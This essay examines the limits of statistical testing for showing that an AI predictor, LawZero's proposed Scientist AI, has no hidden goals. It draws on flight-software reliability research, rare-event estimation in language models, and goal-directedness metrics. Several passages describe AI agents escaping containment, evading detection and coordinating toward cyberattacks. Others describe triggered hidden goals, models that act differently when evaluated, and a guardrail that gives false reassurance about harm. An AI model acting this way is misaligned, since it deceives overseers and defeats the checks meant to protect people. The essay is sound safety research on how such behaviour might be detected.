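# The limits of statistical testing for showing that an AI predictor has no goals

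## The predictor, the claim that it has no goals, and what a test is

A predictor is a trained AI system that returns probabilities for the statements it is given and takes no other action. A user might ask whether a drug will shorten an illness, or whether a piece of code would open a security hole, and get back a number between 0 and 1. A predictor is *goal-free* if nothing selects its answers for their effects on the world. Some researchers hope to build a very capable goal-free predictor and rely on it where a system with goals could do great harm. Before anyone relies on it, someone has to establish that it has no goals, and the obvious way to try is to test it. Reliability engineers working on a related problem showed in the early 1990s that testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates required of flight-control software.

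### The Scientist AI

One detailed proposal for such a system is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are developing at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a formal argument.

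The 2025 paper breaks agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures purely by how well each label fits the evidence is not goal-directed, although it would acquire a preference if someone made it give one label double weight. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only affordance is giving probabilities. Its designers want it to have no goal-directedness at all.

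A language model learns to predict how human text continues, so it learns to imitate people's writing, including the purposes behind it. For the Scientist AI, software first sorts the data into two kinds of record. Measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as something that somebody said, with the source and the date. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for general readers by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, uses Ptolemy as an example. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. The predictor then estimates whether a recorded claim is correct, as it does with other unknowns.

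The target of training is a definite mathematical quantity. Let D be the fixed collection of records, and let P₀ be a starting distribution over possible causal accounts of the world, one that gives shorter accounts more weight. For a statement y in a context x, the correct answer is

P₀(y | x, D),

the probability of y given both the context and the records. Statisticians call this a Bayesian posterior. The training objective measures how far the predictor's answers lie from these probabilities, and it reaches zero only when every answer matches. A real network with limited computing power will only come close. The correct answer can itself be mistaken about the world, if the records are thin or misleading. When Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest, they mean that the evidence and the starting distribution fix its answers, and that the effects of those answers play no part.

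The most important rule for the question of goals concerns feedback. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a version of the predictor because of the consequences of using its answers. The ban covers consequences that have happened and those that someone only predicts or wants, and it extends to the choice among saved versions of the network. The predictor can still learn about consequences. It may estimate how a market would move after traders read its price forecast, but training may not favour one version of it because the market then moved in a particular direction. If somebody records what the market did, the record can be used as an ordinary observation in a later training run. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance, and they call a predictor trained this way "disinterested".

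The full system is still unfinished. The 2026 paper gives requirements for sorting the data but no finished algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues write that much remains to be done. The 2025 plan is to adapt an existing language model as a stopgap, so the predictor would inherit whatever that model had learned from imitating people. The long-term plan is to train the predictor from scratch to avoid this.

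### Why no goals, and how one might arise anyway

The project is a response to AI systems acquiring goals that nobody intended. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay Bengio published in September 2026, describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Bengio and his co-authors attribute such behaviour to ordinary training, in which a model first learns to imitate people, who have drives, and is then rewarded for answers that people approve of. Either step can leave the model with a *hidden goal*, which is one that arose in training, that no designer specified and that the model's ordinary answers do not reveal.

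A hidden goal would matter more in this predictor than in most software because its designers want to use it as a guardrail on other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action causes harm, and surrounding software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Bengio compares the predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The 2025 paper requires the guard to be at least as capable as the system it guards. A predictor with a hidden goal would therefore be a very capable system checking every proposed action, and a series of harm estimates that were too low would be enough to let harmful actions through. The same software also withholds the predictor's own answers when the predictor estimates that releasing them would raise the probability of harm too much, so a hidden goal could also corrupt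 the check on the predictor itself.

Bengio and colleagues would also like the predictor to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. The stakes are similar here, because a predictor with its own goals could propose code with back doors that the researchers fail to notice.

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. The 2025 paper describes several ways in which training might exploit that influence and so give the system a goal. If training rewarded long-run accuracy, a good strategy would be to make the world more predictable. Some forecasts are also self-fulfilling. If forecasting that a bank will fail would start a run on it, and forecasting that it will survive would calm the depositors, either forecast would be correct, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the predictor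 gives. Accuracy also can't determine the answer to a question with an impossible premise, because the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero and any answer satisfies the objective. Lastly, a theory that explains the data well might also contain hidden directives.

Bengio and colleagues have an answer to each. Training uses a fixed dataset and receives nothing back from the world. The system rejects contradictory questions. Users can ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, and the predictor keeps no memory between queries. Against hidden directives, they argue that each extra bit in a theory halves its starting probability, so even ten bits of instructions for an agent would lower that probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Plotting would also use computation that the network needs for accurate prediction. They still call for more research on this threat.

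The caution seems right, because the argument from length applies to the theories, and the trained network only approximates the probabilities those theories imply. Fornasiere and colleagues locate the difficulty in the middle of training. A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal it is moving toward, but the network might acquire one during the optimisation in between. The 2026 paper describes such a case, in which a process in the network's weights would produce plausible explanations and yet, in use, give coordinated false reassurance about harm. The paper also gives a bound, under certain assumptions, on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the nonprofit LawZero, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and falls short of an absolute guarantee.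 There is therefore still plenty of reason to test the finished predictor.

### What a test is

A *black-box test* of a predictor uses only the questions and the answers, and ignores the network's inner workings. Someone who tests a sealed smoke alarm by holding smouldering paper under it is also running a black-box test, because they observe the smoke going in and the noise coming out but never see the circuit.

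A *failure* is an occasion on which the system does not do what it should. Here, the alarm fails if it stays silent when there is smoke. The *failure rate* is the chance of a failure per unit of use. The unit has to be stated, because one failure in a hundred fires is very different from one failure in a hundred years. The natural unit is the fire for an alarm, the flight hour for an aircraft, and the query for a predictor. A *clean test* is a test that produces no failure. If the owner tries the paper fifty times and hears the alarm each time, that makes fifty clean tests.

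Real fires can involve burning fat, a mattress that smoulders for hours or an overheated cable, as well as smouldering paper. Each kind of fire has its own frequency, and this distribution of inputs in real use is called the *operational profile*. An alarm that detects paper smoke every time might miss burning fat, so passing fifty tests with paper would be poor evidence that it works in a kitchen where most fires start in a pan. The failure rate also depends on the profile, so the same alarm can have different failure rates in a kitchen and a garage.

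### Two probabilities

Discussions of testing involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose the factory's records show that 5 in every 100 alarms have a defective sensor, and that a defective alarm stays silent in one fire out of 20. The other 95 are *fault-free*, meaning they have no faults, so their failure rate is exactly zero. The owner cannot tell which kind of alarm is installed.

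That particular alarm has a failure rate of either zero or 1 in 20 per fire, whatever the owner believes. Based on the evidence, the owner is 95% confident that it is fault-free. From the owner's point of view, the chance that it misses the next fire is therefore 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. No alarm the factory makes has that failure rate. The figure combines the owner's uncertainty about whether this alarm is faulty with the failure rate of faulty alarms. A clean test makes the owner more confident that the alarm is fault-free but doesn't change its failure rate.

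With a predictor the confusion can do real damage. *Confidence* in a claim is the probability an assessor gives it. An assessor who is 99.9% confident that a predictor is goal-free has not said that one query in a thousand goes wrong. Conversely, take a predictor whose hidden goal affects one answer in ten million. Its failure rate per query is tiny, and the claim that it is goal-free is nonetheless false. If people send it a hundred million queries a day, the goal affects about ten answers a day, and if the goal picks its moments those may be the ten that matter. (The numbers the predictor itself returns are a separate matter again. They concern drugs, code and proposed actions, and they are not a measure of its own trustworthiness.)

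*Prior confidence* is an assessor's confidence before any testing. The alarm's owner based a prior confidence of 95% on the factory's records of many similar alarms. Nobody has such records for a new kind of predictor, so prior confidence that it has no goals has to come from something else, such as its design or training method.

### The question

The designers do not rely on testing to establish with near-certainty that a predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues concede that black-box behaviour makes it difficult to test or certify that training was consequence-invariant. They also claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but write that experiments can refute this claim and cannot certify it on their own. How much confidence a long run of clean tests can add, and whether any number of them can justify near-certainty, depends on four premises.

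The first is that observers can recognise failures. Anyone can tell that an alarm stayed silent in a smoky room. A harm estimate that turns out too low is harder to interpret because it may come from a hidden goal or an honest mistake. The 2026 safety case deliberately excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes from its scope.

Test conditions also have to resemble the conditions of use. A smoke sensor responds to a staged fire just as it does to a real one, but the 2026 paper cites experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. A predictor with a hidden goal might do the same, and passing its tests would then be evidence only of how it behaves when tested.

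The lower the failure rate an assessor wants to demonstrate, the more tests the system must pass without a failure. In aviation, the benchmark for the most serious failures is about one per billion flight hours. A predictor can answer queries much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flight hours, so the number of tests required may be less of an obstacle for AI than it was for flight software.

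The last premise is that prior confidence is weak, so the tests have to supply almost all of the final confidence. If the design and training method already give strong confidence, the same clean test results can support a much stronger conclusion, but the argument then depends on whether that prior confidence is justified.

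## How many clean tests a low failure rate requires

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from that same operational profile. Each input passes with probability 1 − p. If the outcome of one test has no bearing on the next, all n pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

After a clean run, the tester can ask which values of p would have made that run a fluke. The usual threshold for a fluke is 5%, so the tester rules out every p for which

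(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, and ln 20 is 2.996, so the tester needs about 3/p clean tests. With a threshold of 1%, ln 100 (4.605) replaces ln 20, and the tester needs about 4.6/p.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand or worse takes about 3,000 clean queries at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. For one in a billion, it takes about 3 billion and 4.6 billion. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more queries, but ruling out a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many. If one query fails during the test, ruling out a failure rate of p or worse at 95% confidence takes about 4.7/p queries instead of 3/p.

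The smoke alarm from the previous section had passed fifty tests with smouldering paper. At 95% confidence, that rules out failure rates above about 6% per fire. The factory's defective alarms stay silent in one fire out of 20, so one of them would pass all fifty tests with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or nearly 8%. The owner would need nine more clean tests to rule out this defect at 95% confidence.

The 95% is a classical confidence level, meaning that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of passing. It differs from the assessor's confidence in a particular system, which also depends on how confident the assessor was before testing. The derivation also assumes that p stays constant and that testers notice every failure.

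### The result for flight software

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They argued that software can have a failure rate because its inputs are random, even though a program doesn't wear out and is either right or wrong on a given input in a given internal state. If each input has a probability p of triggering a fault, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

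Butler and Finelli's main example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one unit until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing ten units at the same time would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten units, because such systems are expensive.

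These figures understate the testing needed. They assume the test stops at the first failure, which keeps it as short as possible but gives a very loose estimate of the failure rate. Establishing the target rate at 95% confidence requires a failure-free run three times as long, or about 3.4 million years for a single unit.

The target in the example is ten times stricter than aviation's benchmark of about one failure per billion flight hours, but relaxing it to that benchmark only divides each answer by ten. The benchmark seems less strict when applied to a whole fleet. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a system that just meets the benchmark would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many such systems.

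### What a clean record predicts

An assessor may care less about the failure rate than about whether the next period of use will be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini derived the odds of this for an observer with almost no prior beliefs about it.

Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour, and suppose the observer starts by treating every value of λ as equally likely. For a given λ, the chance of t₀ clean hours is e^(−λt₀). Multiplying this by the flat prior and rescaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives the observer's belief about λ after the test, which has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance that a further t hours pass without failure is e^(−λt), and averaging that over the new belief gives

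∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

with the integral running from zero to infinity.

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has even odds of running for another 1,000 without one. For even odds of running a billion hours without a failure, the program must first complete a billion failure-free hours. For a 99% chance, the failure-free record must be 99 times as long as the period it is supposed to cover.

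Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. They chose it partly because, when there have been no failures, the more usual way of expressing ignorance gives probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the observer can't predict anything. A flat prior also assigns no probability to λ being exactly zero, which matters a lot when the claim under test is that a system has no fault of some kind. An observer with strong grounds for optimism would get better odds from the same record, but those grounds must come from outside the test.

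The result doesn't depend much on using Bayesian methods. Littlewood and Strigini note that classical and Bayesian methods usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong. That difference is small compared with the gap between the failure rates a tester can observe and those a safety-critical system needs, which is several factors of ten.

### Fixing faults along the way

In practice, engineers fix each fault as it appears during testing, so the program fails less often over time. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the record of failures and uses it to estimate the failure rate after the latest fix, so the final version doesn't need a long run without failures.

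Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six bug removals. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly on a straight line, with each removal dividing the failure rate by about four. Flight software that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the 10⁻⁹ target for a ten-hour mission. If extended, the line reaches that probability after 23 removals.

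The last few bugs take too long to find. According to the fitted line, bug 23 appears about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figures were between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

That is only a little better than testing the finished program, because the last bug that must be removed is nearly as rare as the failures the target allows, and testers have to wait for it to appear. It also generously assumes that a line fitted to six points stays straight for another eleven orders of magnitude.

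Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and engineers remove them first. The remaining faults each add very little to the failure rate, so each one takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

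Growth models also tend to assume that fixes work. A bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and the only remedy Littlewood and Strigini could see was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure, so the 3/p bound applies again. The assumption is even weaker for a trained network, because retraining a predictor to remove one bad answer can change weights that affect all its other answers, whereas correcting a line of code leaves the other lines unchanged. After retraining, it's hard to say how many of the earlier test results still apply.

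### Testing faster than real time

Another way to save time is to run the tests faster than the system runs in use. If R is the time one test takes, K is the number of inputs the system handles per unit of time and t is the length of the mission, then Butler and Finelli put the expected wait for a first failure, in a system that just meets its target, at about

R × K × t / P,

where P is the failure probability allowed for the whole mission. The product K × t is the number of inputs in one mission. A system that handles few inputs therefore needs few tests, and if each test is quick, the total wait can be short.

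If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is the same failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, a system that reads ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. The testing time falls to about 32 years at one input an hour, 1.3 years at one input a day, and 16 days at one input a month. Butler and Finelli note that testers can therefore demonstrate ultra-high reliability for some systems in a reasonable time.

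They thought this would rarely help. A flight-control system needs ten inputs a second, and no tester can slow it down. Slow systems also tend to do more work on each input, so R usually grows as K shrinks. Finally, someone has to check whether each answer was right, which can take far longer than producing it.

Adding a growth model doesn't make testing practical for the slower systems either. For a system with one input a minute and tests running a thousand times faster than real use, program A1 would still need 17 bugs removed, and the last would take 42 years to appear.

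### Extrapolating from the tail

The remaining option is to estimate how often failures occur from events that are easier to observe. Engineers do this with physical parts. If a beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold nine, so a test under excessive load supports a claim about ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software lacks this continuity. A program can behave perfectly on one input and fail on a nearly identical one, because failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

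A language model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A request that it refuses once therefore has some chance of getting a harmful answer on another try. Researchers can now measure that chance before anything goes wrong in use, and extrapolate from it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. They measure this for a modest set of test queries and use the riskiest ones to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. They first convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten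 highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

In the main experiment, the queries sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For most of this work, the behaviour was one fixed harmful sentence, because its probability can be computed in a single pass through the model. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but some very large misses raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

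These are decent results for forecasts that extrapolate up to three orders of magnitude beyond the data. The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues warn that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. Estimating a failure rate of one in 10¹⁴ queries from a thousand tests would require extrapolating eleven orders of magnitude.

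*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a benchmark for estimating the probability of much rarer events in much smaller models, with one, two or four layers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also uses it. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes one particular token the model's top-ranked output, when the true probability lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, or about 4.3 billion. Even with that many, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times, so the standard error is nearly half the estimate. Checking a faster estimation method on events this rare therefore takes as many runs as the method was meant to save.

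Some shortcuts search for inputs that trigger the rare output, then adjust their estimates to account for the search. These had the lowest average error in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but only after a calibration step that used the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu found that without that step, these methods often find no trigger for the rarest outputs and return an estimate of zero, which looks to a tester just like a clean test.

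Quadratic logit decomposition works on the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent. This turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones, but the parts aren't independent, and the method overestimates the probability, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event through a series of intermediate levels and multiplies the chances of passing from one level to the next. Its estimates are closer to the truth on average but vary more. It may also rely on activations that no actual text produces. Parulekar and Liu describe its output as diagnostic evidence and say it doesn't certify a model.

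Two further papers from 2026 look at rare outputs for a fixed query, using a technique called importance sampling. The tester makes an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, samples from the copy and then corrects for the alteration. The estimate is the average, over the sampled answers y, of

Φ(y) × p(y) / q(y),

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of that answer under the original model and the copy, and Φ(y) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise.

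Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the copy by pushing the model's activations in a harmful direction. They can estimate harmful-output rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, matching brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the copy instead and estimate the probability of events as rare as 10⁻⁹. Most of these events are the appearance of one particular token in a short text. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, estimates from 128 samples each had errors within about 1.2 orders of magnitude in 95% of runs. The retraining used another 38,400 samples, still far fewer than the hundred million or so that plain sampling would need.

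Both methods are a real advance on 1993 because they use the model's weights instead of treating it as a black box. The tester must also be able to define the failure in advance, and Yang and colleagues' method needs a training signal that leads toward it. The gains shrink for more complicated events. For texts that must contain three given words in any order, the largest gain was elevenfold after accounting for retraining. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't certify that it has covered the paths to failure it never observed.

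The old objection about continuity seems as strong as ever for single queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the riskiest rewording. A tester who had measured only the original would have underestimated the risk from a request with the same meaning by more than eight orders of magnitude.

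Jones and colleagues, however, extrapolate along the distribution of risk over a whole population of queries, not from one query to its neighbour. That distribution can be smooth even when neighbouring queries carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues found the same kind of regularity when estimates for 30% of their 7,725 rewordings gave a good forecast of the worst risks in the other 70%.

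The forecasts hold only if the failures that matter belong to the same tail as the near misses in the test set. A hidden goal could easily violate this condition. Suppose it acts only when a certain trigger is present, and one query in ten million contains the trigger. A test set of 1,000 queries then has a one in 10,000 chance of including such a query. The ten riskiest queries will almost certainly lack the trigger, so the line through them will describe ordinary mistakes accurately but provide no information about the goal.

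These methods would also get less information from a predictor than from a language model. A predictor returns a number and doesn't sample its answer, so a fixed network's answer to a given query is either corrupted or not, and there is no small probability of corruption to measure. A tester could track the size of the errors instead. This might reveal a trend if a goal lowered all the harm estimates slightly, but it would reveal none if the goal had no effect until its trigger appeared.

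### Whether a predictor escapes

The 1993 result applies only partly to a predictor. The figure of a million years is for a system that has to be tested in roughly flight time, on a handful of expensive units. A predictor answers queries quickly, and identical copies can run in parallel. The planned system also keeps no memory between queries, which makes the assumption of independent tests more plausible than it is for a flight computer whose internal state carries over. Angell and colleagues note that people already send language models billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, three days of clean answers would rule out a failure rate of one in a billion per query at 95% confidence.

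The speed that makes testing easy also makes use heavier, though. Suppose people plan to send the predictor N queries over its working life and will accept a probability of at most q that any of them fails. For small failure rates, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is about N × p, so p must be no larger than q/N. Putting that into the 3/p bound gives

n ≈ 3N/q.

This is Butler and Finelli's formula for accelerated testing again, counted in queries instead of years and multiplied by three to reach 95% confidence.

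If a predictor will answer a trillion queries (N = 10¹²) and the chance of any failure must be at most 1%, the failure rate per query must be at most 10⁻¹⁴. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 × 10¹⁴ clean test queries, 300 times the planned use. Faster hardware doesn't change this ratio. If each test query costs a hundredth of a cent to run, the test costs 30 billion dollars, not including the cost of checking the answers.

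Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a smaller number for a similar-sounding requirement. With a flat prior, a 99% chance that the next N queries will be clean requires a record of 99N clean queries, or about 10¹⁴ here. This limits the overall failure probability to 1%, averaged over every failure rate the observer still thinks possible. After 99N clean queries, the observer would still see more than a one-in-three chance that the true risk is above 1%. The figure of 300N comes from requiring 95% confidence that the true risk is no higher than 1%. Under either requirement, the test must be larger than the use it is meant to justify.

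| Planned queries (N) | Clean queries for q = 1% at 95% confidence (300N) | Clean queries with a flat prior (99N) | Time for 300N at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 99,000 | 26 seconds |
| 1 million | 300 million | 99 million | 7 hours |
| 1 billion | 300 billion | 99 billion | 300 days |
| 1 trillion | 300 trillion | 99 trillion | about 820 years |

Gradual deployment doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a predictor has answered 100 million queries without a failure. With a flat prior on the failure rate, the chance that it answers the next million without one is about 100/101. If it does, the chance for the million after that is 101/102, then 102/103, and so on. The chance that it gets through a hundred such steps, reaching 200 million queries, is the product of these fractions, which is 100/200, or one half. The owners can stop at the first failure they notice,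 which helps if that failure is survivable.

The table shows that testing can be practical for a predictor that people consult rarely, a case that never arose for flight software. Bengio and colleagues have two uses in mind. The guardrail is the harder one to test for, because a system in wide use could plausibly run a trillion checks. Advising researchers on whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible might involve only 10,000 questions. Keeping the chance of any failure to 1% would then take 3 million clean queries. Even if the researchers insist on one chance in a million, the requirement is 30 billion clean queries, which would take a month at a billion a day.

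The remaining problem for the adviser is the one Butler and Finelli raised about checking the answers. A reviewer who needs five minutes per answer would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, to check 3 million answers. Software can check answers that are already known, but the researchers would be consulting the predictor about questions whose answers nobody knows.

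## What would count as a failure when the claim is that no goal exists

The bound of about 3/p clean tests assumes that every test visibly passes or fails. That is true of a smoke alarm and mostly true of flight software, because engineers can compare the program's behavior with its specification. A reviewer searching a predictor's answers for signs of a hidden goal has no such specification, and it isn't obvious which claim the answers are supposed to test.

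### Three claims about goals

The claim that a predictor has no goals could mean three things. The strongest is that the network contains no goal at all. A weaker one is that no goal ever shapes the predictor's answers in use, which is enough to make it goal-free. The weakest is that the chance of serious harm from a goal is below a stated level, such as one in a million over the predictor's working life. Each claim implies the next. A network that contains no goal has none to shape its answers, and a goal that never shapes an answer can do no harm, because answering is all the predictor does.

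Testing can estimate the chance of harm because that chance can be expressed as a failure rate. The claim that no goal ever shapes an answer is harder to support because the rate of goal-driven answers must be exactly zero. A single such answer would refute the claim, but n tests that find none cannot rule out rates below about 3/n.

Black-box tests cannot directly show whether a network contains a goal, because they measure only its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability. Tests verify a hypothesis about a system only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results. Otherwise, several hypotheses fit the results equally well and may make different predictions about everything outside the tests. The hypothesis that a system has no goal always has such a rival, the hypothesis that it has a goal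 affecting its behaviour only on a query nobody tried. Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests valuable because they find concrete faults and establish limits on how badly a system can behave under the tested conditions.

Three imaginary predictors show why the distinctions matter. The first forecasts elections from polling records that over-represent one party's voters. Its forecasts for that party are always too high, which helps the party win by attracting donors and volunteers. All three claims are true of it, because its answers come from the evidence, which happens to be skewed. But anyone who looked only at the effects would see a system that reliably pushes its readers one way.

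Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest that intention has a statistical signature: it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. The election forecaster example shows that detecting this signature requires knowing what unaimed behaviour would look like, given the data. If someone had skewed the records on purpose, the forecasts would be identical, and the goal behind them would belong to the person who chose the records. Bengio and colleagues leave that case outside their argument.

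Another predictor estimates a chess player's next move. To do this well, it may run an internal search that compares lines of play and ranks winning ones higher. Part of the network then selects moves for their effects, but only within an imagined game. Whether the network "contains a goal" depends on the definition, but the other two claims are true. Testers can check that the network isn't just outputting the winning moves from its search by asking about beginners, since good predictions would include their blunders.

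Looking inside the network wouldn't settle what counts as a failure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. It also cites several studies that found forward planning inside language models. A tester who finds a plan in a predictor still has to work out whether the plan guides the predictor's own answers or only describes somebody else's behaviour.

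The last predictor has a goal that acts only when a query contains a particular string of characters. Nobody sends that string, so the goal never shapes an answer in use and the chance of harm from it is zero. Tests drawn from the operational profile can't reveal the goal because the profile doesn't include the string, just as they can't reveal a fault in ordinary software if the faulty code never runs. If the predictor later gets new users and one of them sends the string, the claim that no goal shapes its answers becomes false, even though the network hasn't changed.

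### Measuring goals from behaviour

Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness, starting from different ideas of what a goal is. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts the views of two philosophers. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has goals if attributing them to it lets us reliably predict its actions. Jerry Fodor holds that goals are real internal representations that cause the actions. On Dennett's view, observing enough of a predictor's behavior could settle whether it has goals, but on Fodor's, this provides only indirect evidence.

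MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. The tester picks something the system might want and models how a system that wanted it would behave at each level of competence. The score is the amount by which the best of these models beats random guessing at predicting the system's actual behaviour:

max E[log π(d | s) − log(1/k)].

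Here d is the action the system took in situation s, k is the number of actions open to it, and π(d | s) is the probability a model gave that action. The maximum is over the models. In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes there scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

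Experiments tested the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid beside a cliff. Scores fell toward zero as the agents behaved more randomly. The score for the intended goal also fell when the target area grew, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

The measure would give the election forecaster a misleading score if it were applied carelessly. Suppose the forecaster can answer only "high" or "low" and always answers "high", and a high forecast always helps the party. The hypothesis that the forecaster wants the party to win predicts every answer, so the forecaster gets the maximum score of 0.69. Suppose the test also included an equal number of elections in which a high forecast hurts the party just as much, because its supporters stay at home. A forecaster that wanted the party to win would answer "low" in those elections and still score 0.69,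 but the skewed forecaster would keep answering "high" and its score would fall to zero.

Changing the consequences of the answers and checking whether the answers change is therefore much more informative than observing the answers alone. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar for telling true goals from spurious ones, pointing to *Discovering Agents*, a 2023 paper by Kenton and colleagues that examines how a system's behaviour changes under intervention. That method requires someone to label the variables by hand, and its result is only a yes or no.

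The tester also has to guess what the system's goal might be. If a predictor has a hidden goal concerning something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. But any system that behaves deterministically can get the maximum score for the goal of producing its own output, so scoring a language model on its own text would be pointless. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures how much evidence of goals a chosen set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goals.

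Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They ask how an observer could tell whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This objection seems less serious for a predictor, because a tester only needs to know whether some goal shapes the answers, not which one. Their example of a maze with no cheese is more troubling. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like one wandering about. Similarly, the predictor waiting for a string that nobody sends behaves just like one with no goal.

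Other measures address different questions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to know how much of its ability a model puts into the task in its instructions. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result),

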